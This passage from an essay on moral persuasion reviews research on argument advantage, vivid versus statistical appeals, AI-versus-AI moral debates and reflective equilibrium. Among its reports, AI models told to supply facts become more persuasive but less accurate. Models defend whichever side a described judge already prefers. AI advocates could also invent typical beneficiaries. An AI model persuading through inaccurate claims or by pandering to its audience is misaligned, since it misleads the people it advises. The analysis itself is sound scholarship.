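This is a small effect, and discussion may not be its cause. People who talk about politics a lot are also likely to care about it, and may learn which opinions their side expects of them. Eriksson and colleagues reply that talkative conservatives should then be more conservative, and that they found little sign of this. One survey showed no effect among conservatives, but in the other, talkative conservatives were slightly less likely to hold advantaged opinions, an effect half as large as the one among liberals. A small effect like this fits the model if talkative people mostly talk to their own side, but it also fits the simpler explanation that politically active people conform to their group. The surveys did not record which issues people discussed.

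### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

Strimling and colleagues then looked for the same pattern worldwide, using international surveys that had repeated the same moral questions since the 1980s. They registered a test on 25 issues before collecting the ratings of arguments. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies, and 0.54 for the other 15 issues in 14 societies. With all the available data, on 33 issues in 94 societies, it was 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83), so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in opinion change between issues.

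Here are some of the issues. The last column shows how the ratio of supporters to opponents changed in ten years.

| Opinion | Societies | Argument advantage | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 25 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | 93 | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 45 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
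| Abortion can be justified | 93 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Adultery can be justified | 37 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Parents may beat their children | 35 | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | −0.45 | 0.68 |

A ratio that grows by 1.9 would take support from 20% to about 32% in a decade.

The theory predicts the direction of opinion change much better when the measured advantage is large than when it is small. The advantage was at least 0.3 in either direction on 16 of the 33 issues, and opinion moved as predicted on 13 of those. On the other 17, it moved as predicted on six and the opposite way on nine, though sometimes only slightly, so a small measured advantage is almost useless for predicting where opinion will go.

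The successes are also similar to one another. Eleven of the 13 concern sex, marriage or the family, and some are nearly the same question from two surveys, so a single change in attitudes to private life could have produced most of them. Strimling and colleagues also found that opinion moved faster in the advantaged direction in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm and fairness. This supports the theory, but the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero.

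The model's clearest wrong prediction concerns immigrants. Arguments about harm and fairness strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that it fell because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the social and economic consequences. Their model can't account for such changes because it assumes that only opinions change and the arguments stay the same.

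### What the records cannot settle

Average opinion can change without anyone being persuaded. Suppose 70% of young adults and 30% of the oldest people accept divorce, and over ten years young adults replace 15% of the adult population as older people die. Acceptance then rises by six percentage points. Moral argument theory, by contrast, describes changes within a generation. The surveys question new people each time, and the main calculation of worldwide trends does not account for year of birth, so it cannot separate these two kinds of change. Following the same people for decades would separate them. But generational replacement does not explain why young people hold different opinions, or why the gap is wider on some issues than others. Young people may have heard the same arguments at an age when they were easier to persuade.

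Strimling and colleagues discuss two other explanations. According to modernisation theory, people who grow up in prosperity and safety care less about economic security and more about self-expression and individual rights. According to world society theory, a global elite sets norms that governments adopt to gain acceptance, and these norms may influence the public. Strimling and colleagues know of no attempt to use either theory to predict how fast opinion will change on each issue. Making such predictions is an advantage of their own theory, but a theory can make more precise predictions and still identify the wrong cause.

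When the researchers scored positions by their support from arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation with opinion change was −0.65. Opinion moved away from these positions about as reliably as it moved towards positions supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. The researchers take this as confirmation, since only arguments about harm, fairness and liberty should attract new supporters. But the same correlations would appear if religion and traditional authority were losing influence for reasons unrelated to argument.

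Argument advantages have correctly predicted changes between one American survey and a later one, which Eriksson and colleagues consider strong evidence of causation. However, the worldwide trends were similar in the earlier and later parts of the record, with a correlation of 0.66, so anyone who assumed that existing trends would continue could also have made good predictions, whatever was driving those trends.

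Opinions may also influence the choice of arguments. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, describes research which found that people in disputes over women's bodily autonomy often used arguments about harm strategically, not because harm was their real concern. If people choose such arguments after taking a side, a position that is already winning may gain more of them. The close agreement between liberal and conservative raters is only partial evidence against this, because all the raters were judging recent arguments, after decades of change, and nobody has ratings from the 1980s to compare.

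In an experiment described in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked 375 Americans about their values and their views on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then had the participants read short arguments based either on care and fairness or on loyalty, authority and respect for tradition. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments of the second kind persuaded only conservatives. People's values were a better predictor of which arguments would persuade them than their political affiliation was. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling concludes that there is "a built-in moral tilt in the debate".

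This supports the assumption that the model most depends on, but it is only one experiment in one country, and Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on the immediate effects of moral arguments had mixed results. A change of mind after reading a paragraph also does not show that the effect lasts, or that enough people encounter such arguments in daily life to shift opinion across a whole society.

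### AI debates on moral questions

Debaters seem to assume that some positions are easier to argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a contest in which 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The AI system still changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. The researchers did not compare the chosen positions with rejected ones, so the contest does not show how much the choice helped the debaters.

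When every debater argues both sides, researchers can see the effect of the position itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did this with 145 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers started with 300 questions, asked four AI models for their views, and dropped every question on which rewording changed a model's answer. The models then debated one another in speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

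The judge usually chose the same answer each time a question was debated. Agreement between its verdicts on the same question averaged 85.9% when the debaters took turns and 84.5% when they wrote simultaneously. If these figures are the share of verdicts for whichever answer won more often, a judge choosing at random would have scored about 60%. The debaters' skill mattered less than which answer they defended. To compare the models' skill, the researchers had each pair argue both sides of a question and left out ties. In the simultaneous debates, they report a decisive result for 185 of 870 combinations of a question and a pair of models, so neither model came out ahead in about four-fifths of them.

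One of the questions is whether a personal trainer should claim more certificates than they have. If a judge sided against the lie in all 24 simultaneous verdicts, the verdicts alone would not show which of three explanations was right. The judge may have disapproved of lying before the debate began, the reasons against lying may be stronger, or the honest position may be easier to argue, since "don't deceive your clients" fits in a sentence while a defence of the lie needs an elaborate story.

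Carro and colleagues favour the judge's prior view as the explanation, and the sessions with a single adviser partly support them. Advisers argued for each answer equally often, so a judge who believed every adviser would have split its verdicts evenly, but agreement was 77.7%. On the same reading of the figures, the judge must have rejected more than half of the advisers who argued for the less popular answer. Nobody argued against the advisers in those sessions, so the quality of opposing speeches cannot explain this. But the judge may have thought of good objections itself, so the result does not rule out that the more popular answer had stronger reasons behind it.

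A better test would record judges' opinions before the debate and include judges who start on opposite sides. If they ended up agreeing, their earlier views could not be the explanation. Carro and colleagues recorded people's opinions first in their later experiment on factual claims, but nobody seems to have done so with these dilemmas. Testing whether the winning side had better reasons or was just easier to argue would take another step, such as giving the losing side more time or a more skilful advocate. If that side then won, it had lacked time or skill. Another loss would suggest that its reasons were weaker, unless its advocates had missed the best ones.

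When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. The people who judged Liu and colleagues' detective debates, however, seemed to favour the first. In simultaneous debates, the researchers could show the judge each pair of speeches in both orders and average the results.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had earlier said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to contain more evidence. The judge may therefore have been rewarding the position rather than the argument. AI models learn from similar data, so the judge probably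 often shares the debater's view, and a debater arguing for that view would then win more often without arguing any better.

When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model, such as a vindictive person in a dilemma about revenge, the model often chose to defend the side the judge would prefer. An advocate who can choose a side may therefore choose the one the audience already believes.

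Other experiments suggest that moral agreement between AI models depends partly on which model is less likely to change its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models discuss 1,000 dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six discussions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its own in 412. GPT-4.1 was also far more likely to excuse the person asking, so the agreed verdicts moved towards leniency. Similarly, in the opinion model, the group that is harder to move draws the others towards its position. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to what others had already said, so its influence depended on the protocol as well as on its arguments.

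Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested political positions more directly. They gave copies of a model different personalities and had them debate 131 personal conflicts. Characters on the libertarian left kept their original answer and reached agreement most often, while authoritarian characters of the left and right did worse. Moral argument theory would predict this, since left-leaning characters relied more on care and fairness. However, the researchers counted a win whenever a character ended with the answer it had started with, so a character could win by ignoring the other side's arguments. The model also played both sides, and its training may have made it more receptive to one kind of character. The experiment shows that some positions have an advantage in debates between these models, which may or may not match the advantage they have among people.

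### Bias or better reasons

There is a good case that an argument advantage reflects better reasons. People who disagree about an issue agree on which arguments support each side, so the advantage doesn't come only from their loyalties. Conservatives accept all the kinds of argument, including those about harm and fairness. A reason that convinces people with very different values is more likely to be a good one than a reason that only one group accepts. Good moral positions should also be easier to defend than bad ones. Someone who wants to treat a group of people worse than others ought to find it hard to give a reason that everyone, including that group, would accept.

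The opinion model gives grounds for doubt, because its result depends on which kinds of argument people reject. If half of a society accepted only arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, and the other half accepted every kind, the same formulas would move opinion in the opposite direction, even though the arguments were no better or worse. The real trend is progress if liberals are right to ignore appeals to tradition. It would be just as large if they were wrong and it came from a blind spot that is more common than its opposite.

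A defender can answer that no such society is known. In every society with suitable data, Strimling and colleagues found that people on average relied more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. This makes the preference look less like a local fashion, but it could still be a mistake that people everywhere share.

A more practical problem is that the measure of argument advantage counts each kind of argument that applies to a position, however weak. Suppose a policy would give a million people slightly more freedom and treat them slightly more fairly, but would kill a hundred others. Liberty and fairness favour the policy and only harm opposes it, so it would have an argument advantage, though most people would think the deaths decisive. The score also depends on what raters can see from the question alone, so if the policy had other consequences, the better position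 might have the lower score.

Some appeals to authority or loyalty may also be short forms of long arguments about harm. Raters thought that harm, fairness and liberty counted against following a superior's instructions at work when one disagrees with them. But if each member of an aircraft crew acts on their own judgment in an emergency, everyone on board may die. "Respect the captain" persuades only people who already value authority. The explanation that obedience saves lives could persuade anyone who has time to hear it. More time or a better advocate could therefore remove the disadvantage for positions of this kind, which is similar to that of the honest debater who has ten minutes to explain two hours of accounting rules.

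AI advocates might be good at such translations. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written debates with human ones on 60 topics. The AI debaters appealed to at least as many values as people did, though they spread their appeals more thinly within each speech. A capable advocate may therefore find an argument about harm or fairness for almost any position, including bad ones. If so, the argument advantages researchers have measured among people would be a poor guide to which side AI advocates could make persuasive.

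## Experiments on vivid cases and abstract claims

Apart from any argument advantage, a position may gain from being presented vividly, in a concrete and emotionally engaging way. For example, one advocate may have a named person's story while the other has only a statistic or a principle. The experimental evidence that such stories are more persuasive is much weaker than the idea's popularity among fundraisers suggests, and a larger replication of the best-known experiment found no effect.

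### One girl or millions of people

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) describe four experiments at a university in Pennsylvania. They paid people five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and a short description of a little girl. Others gave statistics on hunger in Africa, such as the number of children affected by food shortages in Malawi, which was more than three million. In the first experiment, with 121 people, those who read about the girl gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave an average of $1.17. Psychologists use the term "identifiable-victim effect" for this tendency to help a specific person more than anonymous people.

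Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. These participants gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. A second experiment, with 99 people, tested whether the lesson's wording had sounded like a reproach for giving individuals too much. Telling people that they gave "less" to statistics, instead of "more" to individuals, made no significant difference.

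The third experiment was the most like a debate, because some of the 159 participants saw both kinds of information. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about the girl alone, $1.14 after reading the statistics alone, and $1.43 after reading both. In the fourth experiment, with 165 people, some participants did arithmetic before reading the letter, while others described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave the girl about half as much as those who had described feelings. Donations in response to the statistics were about the same in both groups.

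If these results hold, vividness should help less in a debate than in an advertisement, because an opponent can supply the statistics or warn the judge that a single story can be misleadingly persuasive. This may be enough to offset the effect of vividness when the judge only has to pick a side. But if the judge also decides how much to give, the warning may reduce help for the person in the story without increasing it for anyone else.

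Small and colleagues attribute the effect to sympathy. Reported feelings did predict donations best among people who read about the girl without the lesson, but average feelings did not differ significantly between the groups. The letters also differed in several ways at once. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only the girl's letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help. Her letter was also about a child, while the statistics included adults.

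Being identified is slightly different from being vivid. In an earlier experiment that Small and colleagues describe, people gave more towards a house for a family that "has been selected" than for one that "will be selected". Nobody told them which family it was, so a face or story could not have caused the difference.

### What larger tests found

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and willingness to help. With a correlation of that size, someone who reads about an identified victim will be more willing to help than someone who reads about anonymous ones about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims, or when the appeal had features such as a photograph of a poor child, a victim with little responsibility for their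 own need, or a request for money, all of which the girl's letter had.

Even 0.05 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same studies, allowed for this bias, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. It also repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues with about 1,000 people online. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of repeated experiments, records the attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with a 95% interval up to 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the first Pennsylvania experiment. Since the replication found no effect, it also gave no support to the idea that a lesson can remove it. An effect on real donations remains possible, because the online participants only said what they would give,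 while the people in Pennsylvania had cash in hand.

Hart and colleagues tried to remove the other differences between the appeals. In their first experiment, 924 participants read about one named single mother living in poverty, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with the statistics. The second experiment had 1,085 participants and varied the text and the picture separately. People said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. Neither experiment found a significant difference between appeals about an individual and those about a group.

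An individual's story can work against a cause. Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare policies more after seeing poverty presented as a national problem than after a story about one poor person. Such stories may lead people to hold the individual responsible. This matters for debates about values, where the judge is more likely to be choosing a principle or policy than making a donation.

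Stronger feelings don't always change decisions. In a series of experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and descriptions of a child made people more emotional but not more willing to donate. In one experiment, participants who read a personal letter about a child who had died of cancer felt more emotion but were less willing to donate than those who read a description of a hospital's work. Mood may also matter, since Sabato and Kogut (2021) found in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* that identified victims received more than unidentified ones when participants were in a negative mood, but not when they were in a positive one.

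### Vivid messages, stories and statistics

Researchers have also tested vividness outside charity, for example by replacing abstract words with concrete ones or diagrams with photographs. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Two later experiments suggested why people still believe in the effect. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but vividness did not change their attitudes. A judge who is asked which debater was more persuasive might therefore favour the vivid one, even if the judge's own opinion has not changed.

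Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found a larger effect. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. Even these lower figures may be too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages.

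The results also varied greatly. In two of Blondé and Girandola's own experiments, a photograph changed attitudes by about half a standard deviation more than a scientific diagram did. In a third, larger experiment, the photograph had no advantage. Across all the experiments, vividness had more effect on attitudes when people remembered more of the message, when it gave them more positive thoughts, and when the topic itself was positive. But in one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument.

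Whether stories or statistics are more persuasive depends on the outcome measured and on how emotionally engaged the audience is. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Zebregs and colleagues concluded that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Freling and colleagues found in 2020 that statistics were usually more persuasive, but that anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat or a problem with their own health. A judge deciding whether a claim is true may therefore be swayed more by statistics, while a patient choosing a treatment may be swayed more by a story.

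Stories have a clearer advantage in memory. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, gave people either a statistic or a story and measured their beliefs immediately and again a day later. By then, the effect of the statistics had faded by 73% and that of the stories by 32%. If a statistic moves someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 12, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 8 points of the story's remain after a day. At these rates, a story has more influence than a statistic after a day if its initial effect was at least 40% as large.

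Graeber and colleagues trace the difference to how memory works. People recall a story more easily when its content resembles whatever later reminds them of the subject, while similar but irrelevant memories make the information they need harder to recall. A judge who gives a verdict at the end of a debate mostly avoids this problem, but someone who hears several advocates and thinks about their values for weeks will face it unless they can go back to the figures.

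### Whether abstract arguments change behaviour

*Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested a philosophical argument for giving to charity. Such an argument would have little chance of persuading people if they responded only to faces and stories. The one tested was based on Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think they would have to save the child even if it ruined their clothes, and Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference. The version in the experiment added that evolution can explain why people favour those nearby, so this preference is no evidence that nearby people matter more.

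The pond argument and an emotional appeal with a picture of one child both increased donations, and their effects did not differ significantly. Combining the two was not significantly better than using either alone. The experiment does not cleanly compare philosophical argument with vivid appeal, because the pond argument also asks readers to imagine one child in danger. Philosophers often support abstract principles with vivid cases, so an advocate for a principle can use a vivid case too.

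Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied a longer exposure to argument in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read a philosophy article, discussed the topic in a 50-minute class, and could watch a related video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. In the meat group, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%.

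The design cannot separate the effect of the article from those of the video, the discussion or the influence of classmates. To test the video's effect, a follow-up had 730 students spend about an hour reading and discussing an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched footage from factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the researchers detected no difference between students who had seen the footage and those who had not.

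### What AI advocates change

An AI advocate can write a touching story in seconds, but it seems to persuade people more by supplying facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. They told the models to use different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than when they were simply told to persuade. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed opinions more.

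This suggests that the side with statistics need not lose to the side with a story when both have AI advocates. However, people may have responded to the number of claims without weighing what each one showed, and some may have taken the many facts as a sign that the model knew the subject. If so, a position with a long literature behind it would have an advantage over one that rests on a single principle, regardless of which was better supported.

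The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, about 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. At 62% accuracy, a conversation with 25 claims would include nine or ten inaccurate ones. Nobody in these conversations argued for the other side. An opponent might have exposed some of the errors, but only by using up turns, as when a debater has to answer one unlikely problem after another.

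AI advocates could also reduce differences in vividness. A charity may have no photograph of anyone its work will help, and a human speaker may tell stories badly. An AI model can invent a typical beneficiary for almost any policy, so both sides could describe a specific person. This person would show what is at stake but would not be evidence that the policy works, and a judge would need to know that the person was not real.

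### A patient today and people in the future

Suppose two AI advocates address a person deciding how a hospital spends a sum of money. One argues for an operation for Maria, a nine-year-old who will die this month without it. The other argues for a prevention programme that will save three people ten years from now, though nobody can yet say who they will be.

The closest evidence comes from *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021). Across ten studies, 9,187 participants judged hypothetical medical projects. Some saw and rated only one project. Others saw two side by side, and some of these had to choose between them, as a judge does at the end of a debate.

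| Choice between two projects | Chose the first |
|---|---|
| 3 identified patients or 3 unidentified patients | 73% and 65% (two studies) |
| 1 identified patient or 3 unidentified patients | 13% in both studies |
| 6 patients now or 6 patients in a year | 99% |
| 4 patients now or 6 patients in a year | 80% |

Maria's name and face would therefore win some votes if each project saved the same number of people, but they would probably not outweigh two additional lives. Her advocate has a better chance arguing that she needs help now, since urgency drew far more people than identification did when the numbers were equal.

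These experiments are not enough to predict who would win. Participants who preferred saving four patients now to saving six later gave up a third of the lives, while someone who votes for Maria gives up two-thirds. The participants also considered a delay of only one year, and none was asked to choose between a named patient today and unnamed people in the future.

Hearing both advocates weakens the advantage of an identified patient but strengthens that of immediate need. People who saw only one project rated saving one identified patient about as highly as saving three unidentified ones, but those who saw both strongly preferred to save three. People who saw one project also rated helping four patients now and six in a year almost equally, while those who saw both preferred to help the four. Erlandsson attributes this to comparison giving more weight to features that people consider good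 reasons. Most people think the number of lives saved and the need to help those suffering now are legitimate reasons to prefer a project, but few think the same of whether a patient is identified.

Maria's advocate might also say that the operation would save everyone on the waiting list, while the programme would save only three of the hundreds who will fall ill. People who saw a single project rated it 79 out of 100 on average if it saved six out of six patients, and 44 if it saved six out of 100. This appeal also weakens when people choose between two projects. Only 46% chose to save four out of four patients over six out of 100, and 38% chose to save four out of five.

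The other advocate could describe an imaginary future patient, which would give the decision maker a person to picture, but that person would still be far in the future. A principle might work better, such as the claim that a death matters equally whenever it happens. The pond argument makes a similar claim about physical distance, and it increased donations, but Lindauer and colleagues did not test an argument about time. If the decision maker waits a day, Maria's story will probably keep more of its influence than the figures will, so the advocate for the programme should provide those figures in writing.

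A win for Maria would not prove that vividness had distorted the decision, because there are other reasons to favour her. The forecast for the programme may be wrong, a cheaper treatment may appear, and the hospital has ten years to find more money. An experimenter could isolate the effect of Maria's story by describing today's patient without a name or picture and seeing whether the choice changed. It is a philosophical question whether the emotion her story produces distorts moral judgment or informs it.

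### How large and how reliable the advantage is

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, put these effects on one scale by reanalysing 30 meta-analyses, which covered 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The table converts some of their correlations into the chance that a person who receives the first kind of message will be more persuaded than one who receives the second, assuming responses follow a bell curve. The last column gives the range in which the true effect should fall in 95% of similar new studies.

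| Comparison | Studies | Average correlation | Chance that the first persuades more | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified rather than unidentified victims | 41 | 0.05 | 53% | 40% to 66% |
| Vivid rather than plain message | 37 | 0.15 | 58% | 40% to 76% |
| Story rather than another format | 34 | 0.07 | 54% | 44% to 63% |
| Statistics rather than a story as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | 52% | 32% to 72% |
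| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 63% | 52% to 73% |

The averages are small, and the ranges show that any of the first four choices can backfire. Of the 30 choices O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, only two had a range entirely on one side of 50%. One was giving more evidence. The other was a sales technique in which the speaker briefly confuses the listener and then restates the offer. Specifying the audience or the type of message rarely made the results more predictable. These figures compare two forms of a message, so a small difference does not mean either form is unpersuasive.

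Vividness therefore gives a small advantage on average, perhaps none when the example is an identified victim, and a debater can't count on it in any particular debate. It is likely to matter most when the positions are otherwise evenly matched or when the judge decides from memory. But an AI advocate might gain more than the average. If stories help on some issues and hurt on others, a model that has tried thousands of messages on similar people could learn to use stories only where they help. None of these meta-analyses measured how much a persuader could gain this way.

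## Philosophical arguments about reflection on values

An AI model that has learned which stories move which people could change someone's values as well as their individual choices. Books, friendships and arguments also change people's values, and people regard some of these changes as growth and others as manipulation. Debate is a proposed way to tell growth from manipulation. A person could trust a change in their values if they endorsed it after hearing capable advocates on every side.

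In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a case where such a test would be useful. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them, but can't tell whether it would brainwash them or show them a better way to live. Asking them afterwards won't help, since they would then be an egoist and approve of the change. But if they also heard someone defend altruism and criticise the novel, and still became an egoist, the change would look less like the result of a trick, because an opponent would have had the chance to expose one.

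Few people know a skilled defender of every moral view, but AI systems could defend them all. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* predicts that AI systems will eventually be better at philosophy than people, because developers can train them for it directly, while human philosophical ability was a by-product of evolution. A person listening to their arguments would then be like the weak judge of a factual debate, who understands the question less well than the debaters do.

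### Reflective equilibrium and ideal reflection

The best-known account of how people should revise their moral views comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). In his account, people start from considered judgments, which they make with confidence and in good conditions for thinking. They leave aside judgments they made when upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain. They then look for general principles that would lead to the same judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either one, and they go back and forth until their principles and judgments agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

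In the passages collected in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), Rawls treats the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust as "provisional fixed points" that any theory of justice should fit. People are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so they look to principles for guidance. Even the fixed points are open to revision, and a new case or argument can upset an equilibrium.

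Carlsmith's essay presents a version of the drowning-child argument as three beliefs that conflict: it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, it is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. A person who holds all three must give up at least one to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which. An advocate for charity will attack the second belief, and an opponent will attack the third by arguing that distance matters. The outcome depends on which belief seems firmest after the speeches.

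Rawls distinguishes between considering only principles close to one's present views and considering all possible principles and all the relevant arguments. Philosophers call the results narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. Hearing advocates on every side is an attempt at the wide kind. Rawls doubts that anyone can reach it, and leaves open whether it exists, whether there is only one, and whether the course of reflection affects the views a person ends up with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a 2015 study found that the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

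Rawls uses reflection to justify moral beliefs, while others use it to define what is valuable. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after ideal reflection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell consider defining the aim of AI systems in a similar way, and present debate as a way to approximate such reflection. But they cite Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell. Removing someone's errors may not leave a definite set of values.

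Carlsmith finds it hard to say which process of reflection is ideal. A fully informed version of a person might be so unlike a human being that its values would seem alien to that person. People could choose the process they now prefer, but they may be torn between several. They could accept any process that they would approve of afterwards, but later approval alone doesn't show that the process was sound, because someone who brainwashed them could also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. If the proposal works, it is because rival advocates had the chance to object.

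### Endorsement and ease of argument

The main objection to the proposal is that rival advocates may not have equally easy cases to make:

1. Whether a person endorses a position after a debate depends partly on how easy the position is to argue.
2. How easy a position is to argue depends partly on things that have nothing to do with the strength of the reasons for it.
3. Equally capable advocates do not remove this difference, because it comes from the positions and not from the speakers.
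4. The person cannot tell from their own endorsement how much of it is due to ease of argument.
5. Therefore, endorsement after a debate does not show that a position is better supported.

The experiments on rhetoric and argument advantage give some support to the first premise. The evidence on vividness adds a little more, though the average effect is small. The second premise is plausible because a slogan or a photograph can make a case easier to present without adding a reason. It would be false only if ease of argument always reflected better reasons.

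Whether people endorse a moral view may also depend little on the arguments for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but they were persuaded just as much by advice they believed came from an AI model. When they dealt with a real model, its earlier performance made no difference. In a further study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice if it seems good enough.

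These participants had only one adviser. A listener cannot defer to both advocates when they disagree, so they have to choose between them on some other basis, perhaps the quality of their reasons or how good they sound.

Endorsement is still some evidence despite this objection. Suppose that one of two positions is easier to argue, and that each is equally likely to be better supported. In this invented example, listeners endorse the easier position 95% of the time when it is better supported and 45% of the time when it isn't. The position a listener endorses then has about a 68% chance of being better supported if it is the easier one, and about a 92% chance if it is the harder one. A listener who doesn't know which position is easier can only assume the average, 75%. A change of values towards the harder position therefore deserves more trust.

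### What changes without an answer key

Nobody can measure such percentages for moral positions without first deciding which positions have better support. AI systems can't get the answers from people either, because they will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, as Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

Someone who defines value as the outcome of ideal reflection might reject the second premise. If the only support for a position is that such reflection would lead people to endorse it, an easy win in an ideal debate cannot be a mistake. But the objection doesn't depend on there being a moral truth independent of reflection. Suppose a person thinks speaking order is irrelevant, but would have endorsed the opposite view if the advocates had spoken in a different order. By their own standards, they should not rely on the verdict.

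The theorems about debate also assume that the human judgment at the end of a debate is fixed, but reflection can change that judgment. Suppose the debate about the distant child ends with the question of whether distance matters morally. The listener would have said yes before the debate, but says no after hearing the case for charity.

If the protocol uses the earlier answer, it can show what the person's existing judgments imply but leaves out anything they have learned, which is close to narrow reflective equilibrium. If it uses the later answer, a debater can win by changing the person's judgment instead of predicting it. Soundness then loses its usual meaning, because a claim that was incorrect when the debate began may count as correct by the end. Li and colleagues' protocol raises a similar problem because it can require many runs, and a person who has sat through 100 debates about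 their own values may answer differently in the next one.

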